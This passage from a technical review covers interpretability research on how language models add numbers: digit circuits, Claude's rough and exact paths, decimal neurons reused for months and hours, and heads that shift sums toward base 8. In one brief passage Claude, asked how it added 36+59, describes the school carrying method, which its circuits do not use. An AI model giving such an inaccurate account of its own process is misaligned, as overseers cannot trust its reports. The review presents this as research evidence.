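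The circuits are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Fisher score picks out every neuron whose activity varies with a column, whether or not it affects the answer, while Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect. A small group of neurons could have most of the effect on the answer while many others vary along with them.

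The circuits are different in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. At the "=" sign, where it has to write only the hundreds digit, it has a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that starts out large but shrinks sharply after a few layers, and no units circuit. The researchers suggest that the tens circuit determines whether a carry will change the hundreds digit.

### What happens to the carry

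None of the problems in these main experiments involve carrying, so no column adds up to more than nine. A sum like that has the same digits in base 10, base 11 and base 16. The swaps show that Llama and OLMo work by columns, but a column adder for base 16 would have passed the same test.

A supplementary experiment on Llama 3 8B gives more evidence about the base by testing whether the units circuit also controls the carry. The researchers gave the model 347+231 again but replaced the units circuit's activity with its activity from 347+415, where 7+5 makes twelve. The answer should change from 578 to 582 if the units circuit also controlled the carry, or to 572 if it controlled only the last digit. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. The same happened when the researchers swapped the activity of a tens circuit that should have sent a carry to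 the hundreds.

They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. The swapped neurons brought over 7+5 as the 2 in 572, with ten already subtracted and no carry, which suggests that the units circuit is itself decimal. To add column by column in base 8, a model would need this circuit to subtract eight instead of ten, and the separate carry mechanism to respond at eight.

The experiment doesn't locate the carry mechanism, so it doesn't show whether the threshold of ten is fixed or a prompt could shift it.

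### A table of last digits in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known example of a decimal last-digit circuit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in a model like this often have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers, made of 30 million "features" that are active more rarely and are easier to interpret. They traced how the features influence one another on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

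For 36+59, they found two paths that run side by side:

- A rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
- An exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at a sum that ends in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. As in addition by angles, neither path needs an explicit carry. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1, so a model's account of its own arithmetic is poor evidence about its circuits.

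The feature that turns a 6 and a 9 into a 5 works like one entry in a memorised table, and Claude also uses it outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starts at minute 6 and lasts 38 to 39 minutes, in a table of costs that rise by a constant amount, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 of the journal appeared in 1995, which can be calculated as 1959+36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6+9 with the one for 9+9, Claude's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

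The table can also supply an intermediate step. In the expression (4+5)·3, the features for 4+5 promote 9 as the answer, but other features that respond to a longer expression use the 9 for the multiplication, and Claude answers 27. A model that corrects or converts a decimal sum to answer in base 8 would need the same ability to use a sum without giving it as the answer.

This is strong evidence for reuse, though only within decimal. The durations, costs and years are all written in decimal, so adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 always gives a sum that ends in 5. In base 8, 28 of the 64 digit pairs add up to eight or more. A model would need a new entry for each of those 28 pairs and could keep its entries for the other 36.

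Switching to base 8 might disrupt the rough path less. For 25+16 it gives a number near 41. If another part of the model determined that the octal answer ends in 3, the closest candidate would be 43, which is correct. This works whenever only the units column carries, because the octal and decimal answers then differ by 2. It fails when the second column carries too. For example, 77+77 is 154 in decimal but 176 in octal, which is too far away. Lindsey and colleagues didn't try other bases, so we don't know whether Claude could combine the paths this way.

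They report that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are among the successes. The experiment on the journal citation is stronger evidence than the diagram of 36+59 because it changed the actual model's output.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues asked how far this reuse extends in three Llama-3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They wrote each problem as a bare sum, a line of Python and a short story, always with the answer as the next token. For each format, they ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, then kept those near the top of all three rankings.

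In Llama-3-8B, keeping about 100 to 500 such neurons per layer and replacing the rest with averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right answer in addition and subtraction. Removing only the shared neurons eliminated much of that preference, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and the first half of the network stayed intact, so the result concerns the later MLP layers, where the model forms the answer.

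The models often solve a problem in one format and fail it in another. Llama-3.2-1B got 73% of the multiplications right when they were written in Python but only 21% as bare symbols. When a model solved a problem in only one format, copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from that format into the failed one repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication.

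They infer that the formats use one circuit in different states of activity. That is plausible, but the repair rate is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The copied activity came from a run in which the model had solved the same problem with the same operands. Because these neurons push towards the answer, copying their activity may simply supply it. The failed run could have gone wrong earlier, for instance in picking the operands out of a story.

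The shared neurons also have broadly similar roles in every format, but many match an extra pattern in one format or lose one in another. Naganna and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, 54% of the addition neurons belonged to exactly the same families of heuristic in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Both are well above chance, which was about 5% for addition, and partial agreement was much higher. They report that shared neurons "consistently" belong to the same families in every format, which is a stronger claim than their figures for exact agreement support.

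### Why base 8 is a harder test

Changing a problem's notation doesn't change its numbers or its answer. "25+16=", the same expression in Python, and a story about 25 apples and 16 more all lead to 41. Once the model has identified the two numbers and the operation, it can use the same computation for all three. A neuron that fires on 25 and 16 and makes 41 a more likely output therefore promotes the correct answer in each format.

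Changing to base 8, by contrast, leaves the symbols in "25+16" the same but changes the answer to 43, so the neuron that promotes 41 is now wrong. Passing the first test therefore gives no reason to expect success in the second, and it might even be a bad sign. If the neurons respond to 25 and 16 whatever the surrounding text, they may well respond in a prompt that names base 8, and a later part of the model would then have to counteract them.

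Copying activity from "25+16=" into a base-8 prompt would probably produce 41 however the model normally adds in base 8, so it wouldn't show whether the model uses its decimal adding neurons there. Removing the shared neurons while the model adds in base 8 would be more informative. If accuracy fell as far as it does in decimal, the model would need those neurons for octal sums too, and if accuracy didn't fall, it would have to be using something else.

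### One mechanism or three

Much of the disagreement between the accounts based on heuristics, digit circuits and periodic features disappears once we translate one description into another, though the papers partly present them as rivals. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only a partial view of a more complex mechanism, while *Modular Arithmetic* argues that models add in a far more organised way than a bag of heuristics implies.

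Take a neuron that fires when the result *n* ends in 1. The function it computes is a sum of waves:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-1)}{10} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n \text{ ends in } 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The term for *k* = 1 has period 10, the one for *k* = 2 has period 5 and the one for *k* = 5 has period 2. "Ends in 1" is thus at once a digit pattern, a possible output of the units circuit and a combination of decimal waves. Similarly, a neuron for a broad range of results corresponds mostly to long waves. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that write the sum to periodic features, which fits this well because both descriptions apply to the same neurons.

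Heuristics and digit circuits also overlap in practice. *Modular Arithmetic* examines the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in each circuit and layer, and many follow familiar heuristics. A neuron for even results was in the units circuit, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. The paper suggests that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, but calls this analysis preliminary. This explanation can't account for a neuron that detects multiples of 13, because no single digit determines whether a number is a multiple of 13.

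The accounts do make different predictions about the tens digit. In Claude's two-path method, as in addition by angles, a rough size and an exact last digit together determine the answer, so no part of the model has to hold the tens digit separately. The carry experiment on Llama 3 8B tests this. After the swap, the model had a rough size of 578 and a last digit of 2. The closest number ending in 2 is 582, which is four away, while 572 is six away. If the digits in the test problems were evenly spread, choosing the closest number would add an extra ten to the answer about half the time. But answers without the extra ten, such as 572, gained much more probability than answers with it. Llama 3 8B therefore seems to hold the tens digit as a digit, at least in part. This agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that the helix for the sum fits a Llama model less well than GPT-J, so the models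 may differ in how they handle the tens digit.

A second disagreement concerns how the operands combine. The Clock algorithm uses one general operation for 6+9 and 7+8, which both produce the same total rotation. A lookup table has a separate entry for each, with the same result. Claude's feature for 6+9 is evidence for a lookup table, and the experiment with the journal citation shows that the feature has a real effect. But Lindsey and colleagues trained their features to be active rarely, which tends to divide a smooth circle into separate points. Their method could therefore produce something like table entries from a network that adds by rotation.

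If a model adds by rotation, it could reuse the operation for base 8 once it had features with period 8. If it looks up pairs of digits, it would have to learn the 28 new entries from examples of octal sums, and its training text contains few of them.

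## Decimal addition behind months, weekdays and hours

The circuits described so far were found almost entirely using problems about decimal numbers. Calendar and clock questions are different because months repeat after 12, weekdays after 7 and hours after 24. A model could learn a separate kind of addition for each cycle, and the first evidence seemed to suggest that models do this.

### Circles of weekdays and months

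In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the weekdays and the months in calendar order around circles in their activations. They also gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, so the circles alone aren't enough to answer the questions.

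To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circles, the researchers edited the activations at the word for the day, moving the point on the circle to a different day and setting everything else to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. The circle therefore gives the rest of the network enough information to determine the day in the question.

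The researchers intervened before the model does the addition, so the result shows how the model identifies Monday but not how it adds two days to it. The model could move two sevenths of the way round the circle, or it could look up a number for Monday and add 2.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. When they moved the activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle tracks continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases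 like "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Seven separate states suit a lookup well, but they don't rule out rotation, since adding a whole number of days always leads from one state to another.

### Where the answers go wrong

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "What month is six months after August?" for every starting month and every offset up to 24. They did the same for weekdays with offsets up to 14 and for hours with offsets up to 48. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent. "Sum" is the offset plus the number of the starting month, day or hour, so August plus six is 14.

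| | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of at most one cycle | 82 | 92 | 97 |
| Offset between one and two cycles | 49 | 51 | 45 |
| Sum in the first cycle | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Sum in the second cycle | 68 | 88 | 81 |
| Sum in the third cycle | 31 | 25 | 18 |

The 144 month questions use offsets of up to twelve months. The model correctly answered all 66 that stay within the year, but missed about a third of the 78 that go past December. If it computed months by moving round a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. The model therefore seems to represent the year as having a beginning and an end.

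But accuracy also depends heavily on the wording. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, made only one mistake on the month questions of Engels and colleagues, which also include 78 that go past December. They phrased the questions differently and compared only the scores of valid answers. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B in what month a pregnant woman will give birth, its accuracy fell to 19%. The wrap-around errors are therefore useful evidence about the mechanism, but weaker than an intervention.

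Both teams also found that the models are bad at the same problems when they are written in mathematical notation. Feucht and colleagues asked 1,000 questions of the form "What is (*a* + *b*) mod *k*?", with *k* from 2 to 100, and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly for most values of *k*, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they limited the sums to the same range as in the calendar and clock questions, the model did worse than on those questions. So it does not turn 14 into February using a general ability to take remainders that it can apply on request. Converting a decimal sum to base 8 requires either such an ability or memorised conversions.

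### Locating the sum

To find where the model combines the month and the offset, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. This form of patching copies only a few directions of a vector and learns which directions to copy.

The researcher first proposes an algorithm with named quantities, such as the starting month, the offset and the answer. Suppose the quantity of interest is the starting month, the original prompt asks for two months after April, and a second prompt asks for six months after October. If the model follows the algorithm, copying only the starting month from the second prompt should make it answer "December", two months after October. The search looks for *k* directions that have this effect. With these directions as the columns of a matrix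 $R$, the patched vector is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o),$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original prompt and $h_c$ from the second one. The formula removes what the original vector contains along the *k* directions, puts in what the second vector contains, and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts $R$ over thousands of such pairs while the model's weights stay fixed. The score is the percentage of new pairs for which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

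As *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) explains, the basic method doesn't determine how many directions a quantity needs. Feucht and colleagues therefore tried every value of *k* up to 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and plain sums. They searched each layer separately at the last token of the prompt, using only questions that the model answers correctly. The quantities changed places in layer 18 of the model's 32 layers:

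| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain sums | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could replace the starting month or the offset separately. Just after it, the success rate for replacing the starting month was about 80 points lower, and they could replace the answer instead. This MLP therefore does much of the combining of month and offset, and it does the same for the operands in plain sums. Those operands are harder to separate before the MLP, which suggests that earlier layers have already partly mixed them.

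The researchers also looked for the circle of months at the last token, where this combination happens, but couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25. So at layer 18 the model has the information it needs for the answer, but apparently not yet as a position on the circle. The researchers searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a fainter circle.

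### Fourteen or February?

The search alone can't show whether layer 18 contains "14" or "February", because both lead to the same answer. The paper that introduced the method reports a similar problem. Some directions behaved as if they encoded whether one word entails another, but they could be decomposed into representations of the words themselves.

Feucht and colleagues answered the question by patching activations between "6+8=" and "six months after August". They combined the directions they had found for the answer in two tasks and copied activations along those directions, without further training.

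Patches from plain sums worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without a patch. Patches from month questions into plain sums produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. These patches never made the name of a month more likely.

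The patches into plain sums are the stronger evidence against a separate addition for months. Month questions whose sums are 9 and 21 both have the answer September, yet they gave different numbers after patching. A mechanism that added in a cycle of 12 would have discarded the difference between 9 and 21. The researchers also learned the directions for each task separately, so the patch is unlikely to have worked only through an accident of the search.

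These results show that the model adds without wrapping round, but they don't by themselves show that it adds in base ten, because fourteen is the same number in every base. The answers that were 100 too high are a first sign of decimal arithmetic, because features with decimal periods up to 100 can't distinguish 14 from 114. Features with periods 8 and 64 would instead confuse 14 with 78. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds in calendar questions, because the sums are always small.

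### Steering with decimal circles

The researchers tested the decimal features directly with probes trained only on plain sums. Each probe reads the position of a sum on a circle with one period. To steer the model, they moved the activations at layer 18 to the position of another sum on several circles at once. For example, "four months after March" has the sum 7, so moving the activations to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June.

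The steering experiments used the periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and also 20 and 50 for months and hours. The longer periods matter because 4 and 14 fall on the same points of the circles for 2, 5 and 10, but 4 means April and 14 means February. In every task, the intended answer became the most likely one on average, but results for individual questions were much more uneven. Steering worked well for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

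The tenfold enlargement remains a serious limitation, because a model may react to an unnaturally large signal even if the same signal has little effect at its usual strength. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, acknowledges this and calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

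### Twenty-eight neurons

The neurons provide evidence that doesn't depend on enlarging anything. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely along the directions for the answer. They found 28 for plain sums, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The same criterion gave 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28 for plain sums.

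They then set the activity of either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with offsets of at most one cycle for the first three tasks. The figures for the unchanged model differ slightly from those above.

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in this layer | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
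| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Plain sums | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the layer, about 14,000, lowered it only to 86%. Most of the additional errors came from sums with two large operands, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods. The 28 are only part of the adding mechanism. Both tests left all the other layers intact, and the model still did far better than guessing without the 28.

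The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. This is the most direct evidence that the model uses decimal features for the calendar. For the question "four hours after 18:00", the vectors within each of the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 add up to an arrow that points to the position of 22 on that group's circle. The two neurons with period 2 register whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers removed only these two, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the correct one.

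Individual neurons also show how the layer might combine two numbers, which is the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Llama's MLP is "gated", which means that each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. For a stream vector $h$, the neuron adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)\,d,$$

where $g$ and $u$ determine the two readings, $d$ is the vector it writes, and SiLU is a function that lets large positive values through and suppresses large negative ones. One neuron in the period-5 group uses the first reading to detect whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the second to detect whether the offset leaves 1 when divided by 5. The product of the two depends on both numbers, just as the products in the rule for adding angles do.

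In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the work this way, but none do in plain sums, where both readings respond to both operands. The neurons show that the model has a way to multiply information about two numbers within a single layer, but not that it follows the Clock algorithm exactly.

### The right sum and the wrong month

Patching also helped to explain the wrap-around errors. October is month 10, so twenty months later is month 30, which wraps around to June. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, copying its activations into a plain sum still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In most of these questions, then, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into the right month. The patch worked about as often on month questions in general, so some of the other 37% may be failures of the patch rather than errors in adding.

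The researchers did not study how the model makes this conversion. Its accuracy falls as the sums grow, from 100% in the first year to 68% in the second and 31% in the third. A rule for subtracting twelves should work about as well for 20 as for 14. The decline suggests instead that the model has memorised pairs, such as 13 with January, and learned them less well for larger numbers, but this is only a guess.

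In a follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the month questions to sums of up to 96, and Llama-3.1-8B got only 36.3% of them right. They then trained a small set of added weights solely to bring the model's layer 18 representations of the starting month and the offset closer to ideal circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, with no feedback on whether its answers were right. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as with ordinary training on correct answers (71.9%).

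A training target at layer 18 can change only the weights up to that layer. The later layers, which turn the sum into a month, were therefore unchanged, yet they produced the right month twice as often. They must be able to convert many of the sums they normally get wrong, so at least part of the problem is in the input they receive.

However, when Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaner circles into the original model, its accuracy rose by just one percentage point, to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. The conversion thus seems to depend on something besides these decimal circles, and nobody has yet identified it.

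Ordinary training on correct answers also strengthened the model's features for the sum with decimal periods much more than those with other periods up to 60, even though the task has a cycle of 12.

### What months have in common with base 8

The weekday results fit the account least well. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday questions into plain sums, the results were four too high, as if Monday were the fifth day. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They admit this is messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. They have solid evidence that it uses the adding neurons for weekdays, but not that it adds 3 to a fixed number for Friday.

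The study also covers only one model and only questions that count forward. The model might use a different mechanism to count backward, as in "what month is four months before July?", and other models might use different mechanisms too.

The main limitation of this evidence for number bases is that a cycle of 12 is not the same as base 12. In base 12, fourteen is written "12", meaning one twelve and two ones. To answer the month question, a model needs only the two and can ignore the completed year, but to write a sum in base 8, it needs both the number of eights and the remainder. There are also only twelve months, and everyday questions rarely involve sums above 24, whereas sums of two-digit base-8 numbers go up to 126 in decimal. A model could therefore answer many month questions from memorised pairs, but memorisation would cover much less of base-8 addition.

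The offsets are also ordinary number words, such as "six" and "twenty", so the model can use their decimal features immediately. With a base-8 prompt, it could fail at reading the numerals, before it adds anything.

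## Correcting a decimal sum to answer in base 8

A model that answers in base 8 by correcting a decimal sum would have to turn 41 into 43, just as Llama-3.1-8B turns a decimal sum into a month. Ye and colleagues looked for a later step of this kind in Gemma-2 9B, starting with an easier task in which the change is the same for every sum.

### Off-by-one addition

In off-by-one addition, every answer is one too high. The prompt gives solved examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, without explaining the rule, then asks for 3+3. A model that has inferred the rule answers 7 instead of the ordinary sum, 6.

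Ye and colleagues gave this task to six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using numbers up to 999. They kept the right answer out of the examples so the models couldn't copy it. All six could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. In a conference talk, Ye and colleagues showed Llama-3 8B completing "2+2=" with 5 after the single example 1+1=3.

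To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran Gemma-2 on pairs of prompts that differ only in the answers to the examples, which are correct in one prompt and one too high in the other. They then used path patching to copy the output of single attention heads from the run with correct answers into the run with shifted answers, letting each change reach only one chosen later part of the network. If this moved the answer from 7 back towards 6, the head had helped add the extra one.

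They found 18 such heads and sorted them into three groups. Their hypothesis about what the groups do is:

- Eight *previous token heads* work at the answers to the examples. After "1+1=", the model has already drafted a 2, but the next token turns out to be 3. These heads look back from the 3 to the "=" sign and record the mismatch.
- Six *function induction heads* work at the last "=" sign. They look at the answers to the examples, pick up the recorded mismatch and write "+1" into the residual stream.
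- Four *consolidation heads* in the last two layers weigh 6 against 7.

The name "function induction" comes from ordinary induction heads, which help models repeat text. If "Llama 0" appears early in a document, an induction head makes "0" more likely after the next "Llama". A function induction head carries over an operation instead of a token.

The evidence is strongest for the function induction heads. With 16 examples and single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with those from the ordinary prompt, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Setting the six heads to zero had the same result as replacing their outputs, which matters because outputs copied from an ordinary sum could themselves have pushed the model towards the ordinary answer.

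Together, the consolidation heads push the model towards the ordinary sum, and so work against the function induction heads. Ye and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the consolidation heads exist.

### A shift that needs no sum

The "+1" also works in prompts that contain no addition. The researchers gave Gemma-2 prompts like "2=2, 3=", which it would normally complete with 3, and added the outputs that the function induction heads had produced during off-by-one addition. This made the model more likely to answer 4.

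Several heads each supply part of the shift. For a number *x*, one head raises the score of *x* + 1, another lowers the score of *x*, and another raises the scores of all larger digits. Producing a clear "+1" took nine heads, the original six and three weaker ones. When the examples were off by two or by minus one, the output of several heads changed to match.

The same heads help with tasks that involve no numbers. In one, the model must replace each letter with the letter two places later in the alphabet. In another, it must answer multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one. Accuracy on both tasks fell when the researchers replaced the six heads, and fell to about zero when they replaced all nine.

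These heads therefore aren't tied to base ten. They shift digits or letters by whatever small amount the examples require. If a model uses them to answer in base 8, any dependence on base ten must come from the sum they shift.

### How much to add

To correct a decimal sum, a model has to know how far it is from the base-8 answer. There is a general rule for this. Number the places from zero, starting with the units, and let $n_i$ and $m_i$ be the digits of the two numerals in place *i*. Let $k_i$ be 1 if place *i* carries in base *b* and 0 if it doesn't, with $k_{-1} = 0$. The digit to write in place *i* is then

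$$s_i = n_i + m_i + k_{i-1} - b\,k_i.$$

Now read all the numerals as if they were decimal, so that place *i* is worth $10^i$. Without the carries, the digits would add up to the ordinary decimal sum *D*. A carry out of place *i* removes $b \cdot 10^i$ from that place and adds $10^{i+1}$ in the next one, so it changes the total by $(10 - b) \cdot 10^i$. The base-*b* answer, read as a decimal numeral, is therefore

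$$A = D + (10 - b)\sum_i k_i\,10^i.$$

In base 8, each carry adds 2 in the place where it occurs:

| Sum in base 8 | Decimal sum | Places that carry | Correction | Base-8 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60+16 | 76 | none | 0 | 76 |
| 25+16 | 41 | units | 2 | 43 |
| 13+35 | 48 | units | 2 | 50 |
| 60+30 | 90 | eights | 20 | 110 |
| 57+64 | 121 | units and eights | 2 + 20 = 22 | 143 |

For bases above ten the correction is negative. In base 11, for example, 25+68 is 93 − 1 = 92.

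The decimal sum alone doesn't determine the correction. Both 25+16 and 20+21 give 41 in decimal, but in base 8 the answers are 43 and 41, because only the first sum has a carry. The model therefore also has to check whether the units digits of the operands add up to eight or more. Off-by-one addition requires no such check, which makes it a much easier task.

### Base 8 inside Gemma-2

For the base-8 test, Ye and colleagues put 32 solved sums in the prompt and didn't name the base. They used only sums with two-digit answers in both bases, so the correction was always 0 or 2. They suggest that the model adds in decimal in its early layers and that the function induction heads then adjust the result, and they distinguish three cases:

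- If the units digits add up to less than 8, the decimal sum is already right.
- If they add up to 8 or 9, both digits of the decimal sum must change, as in 48 to 50.
- If they add up to 10 or more, only the units digit must change, as in 41 to 43.

The formula gives the same correction, +2, for both kinds of change. They differ only because adding 2 to 48 produces a decimal carry. This difference matters for Gemma-2 because it writes one digit at a time, so it has to change the 4 in 48 to a 5 before it writes the units digit.

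The researchers ran 100 prompts for each case and recorded which digits of the decimal sum the model changed. The correct behaviour is in bold.

| Units digits add up to | Neither digit | Units only | Left digit only | Both digits | Neither digit, with the six heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | **93** | 6 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 or 9 | 68 | 0 | 16 | **16** | 100 |
| 10 or more | 83 | **14** | 0 | 0 | 100 |

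(The last row adds up to only 97, and the paper doesn't describe the other three answers.)

With the six heads replaced, the model gave the plain decimal sum in all 300 cases. Every correction it made, right or wrong, therefore depended on these heads. But even with the heads intact, it usually failed to correct sums that needed it.

A model that ignored the examples and added in decimal would score 100% on the sums in the first row, so the 93% there is not evidence of skill in base 8. If the two-digit operands were spread evenly, about 64% of the sums that Ye and colleagues allowed would need no correction. A purely decimal adder would then score about 64%, and Gemma-2, at the rates in the table, would score 65%. Ye and colleagues report that base-8 accuracy dropped substantially when they replaced the heads, but they drew the sums for that test separately, so the mix of cases may have been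 different. Wu and colleagues kept only sums with at least one carry, and Gemma-2 would get about 15% of such sums right when the answer has two digits.

According to Ye and colleagues, the model can infer a simple function such as "+2" from examples but struggles to infer when to apply it.

The table suggests that the model detects some of the cases that need correcting. It changed at least one digit in 32 of the 100 sums whose units digits add up to 8 or 9, but in only 14 of those where they add up to 10 or more, and in 7 of those that needed no change. One possible reason is that base 8 has no digit 8 or 9, so a decimal sum ending in either is visibly wrong. A sum ending in 1, like 41, has only valid base-8 digits whether or not it needs correcting.

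In 16 cases the model changed only the left digit of the decimal sum. For 13+35, this would turn 48 into 58 instead of 50, and 58 isn't a valid base-8 numeral. A model that added 2 to the decimal sum as a single quantity wouldn't make this mistake. Gemma-2 seems to correct each digit separately as it writes, so the proposed algorithm, which makes a single decision about each sum, is a rather idealised description.

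The heads may also blend the examples. If most of the examples in a prompt need no correction and the rest need +2, a head that gathers mismatches from all of them would write only a weak "+2". This usually wouldn't change the answer, but it would sometimes change a sum that was already right. Ye and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small transformer trained from scratch on a mixture of ordinary and off-by-two sums. It got 76% right on off-by-one prompts but only 16% and 11% on the two tasks it had trained on, so it seems to have averaged them. The experiment was preliminary and used a very different network, so it makes blending in Gemma-2 only a little more plausible.

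### The "add 22" shortcut

The idea that a model might treat base 8 as decimal addition plus a constant came from earlier work on prompt optimisation, in which one language model improves the instructions given to another. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write instructions for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They gave GPT-4 some base-8 sums with their answers but did not name the base.

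GPT-4's first instruction was to add the two numbers, which gave no correct answers. After three rounds of revision, the instruction was to add the numbers and then add 2 if both were below 50, or 22 if either was 50 or more. This raised accuracy to 35% on the 20 sums used to compare instructions. In another run, GPT-4's final instruction was to add 22 every time, and with a rival optimisation method it was to add 20.

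These constants are the corrections in the formula. The sums came from Wu and colleagues' collection, so each needed a correction of 2, 20 or 22. If the operands were spread evenly over the octal numerals from 0 to 77, the correction would be 22 for 36% of the sums, 20 for 36% and 2 for 28%. An instruction that always adds 22 could therefore give the right answer for more than a third of the sums without doing any arithmetic in base 8.

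The longer rule uses "50 or more" as a rough sign that the left column carries. It works for 75+7, where 82 + 22 gives the correct 104. It is always wrong when only the left column carries, as in 60+30, because those sums need 20 added and the rule never adds 20. The rule would be right for 55% of the sums if applied without mistakes.

In base 9, 10 − *b* is 1, so the formula gives corrections of 1, 10 and 11. GPT-4 came up with two of these, "add 10" in one run and "add 11" in another.

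The next table gives text-davinci-003's accuracy in per cent, averaged over five samples of the data. In the middle two columns, the instruction included the base from the start. In the last column, GPT-4 had to infer the task from examples.

| Base | Base named, original instruction | Base named, improved instruction | Base not named, improved instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.8 | 28.2 | 37.8 |
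| 9 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 29.4 |
| 11 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 25.6 | 52.2 | 58.0 |

In bases 8 and 9, the instructions that GPT-4 inferred from examples were often just "add a constant", but text-davinci-003 did better with them than with instructions that named the base. GPT-4 correctly identified base 16 numerals as hexadecimal, but it mistook base 11 numerals for hexadecimal too. When the researchers hinted that the sums might be in a different base, GPT-4 once identified base 8 as base 80.

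These results show that decimal addition with a crude correction was easier for text-davinci-003 than following a correct description of base 8. But the instruction spelled out the correction, so the results are not evidence about whether a model corrects its sums internally. Only the experiment on Gemma-2 provides evidence on that question.

### How much of the mechanism is established

Replacing the six heads shows that Gemma-2 needs them to give any answer other than the decimal sum. Ye and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the model first computes 41 and then changes it to 43. They have some evidence about the order of the steps for off-by-one addition. When they applied the model's final readout to earlier layers, the scores of the ordinary and shifted answers differed little between the two kinds of prompt until about layer 25 of 42. They report no such test for base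 8, so nobody has yet observed the model computing 41 before it gives 43.

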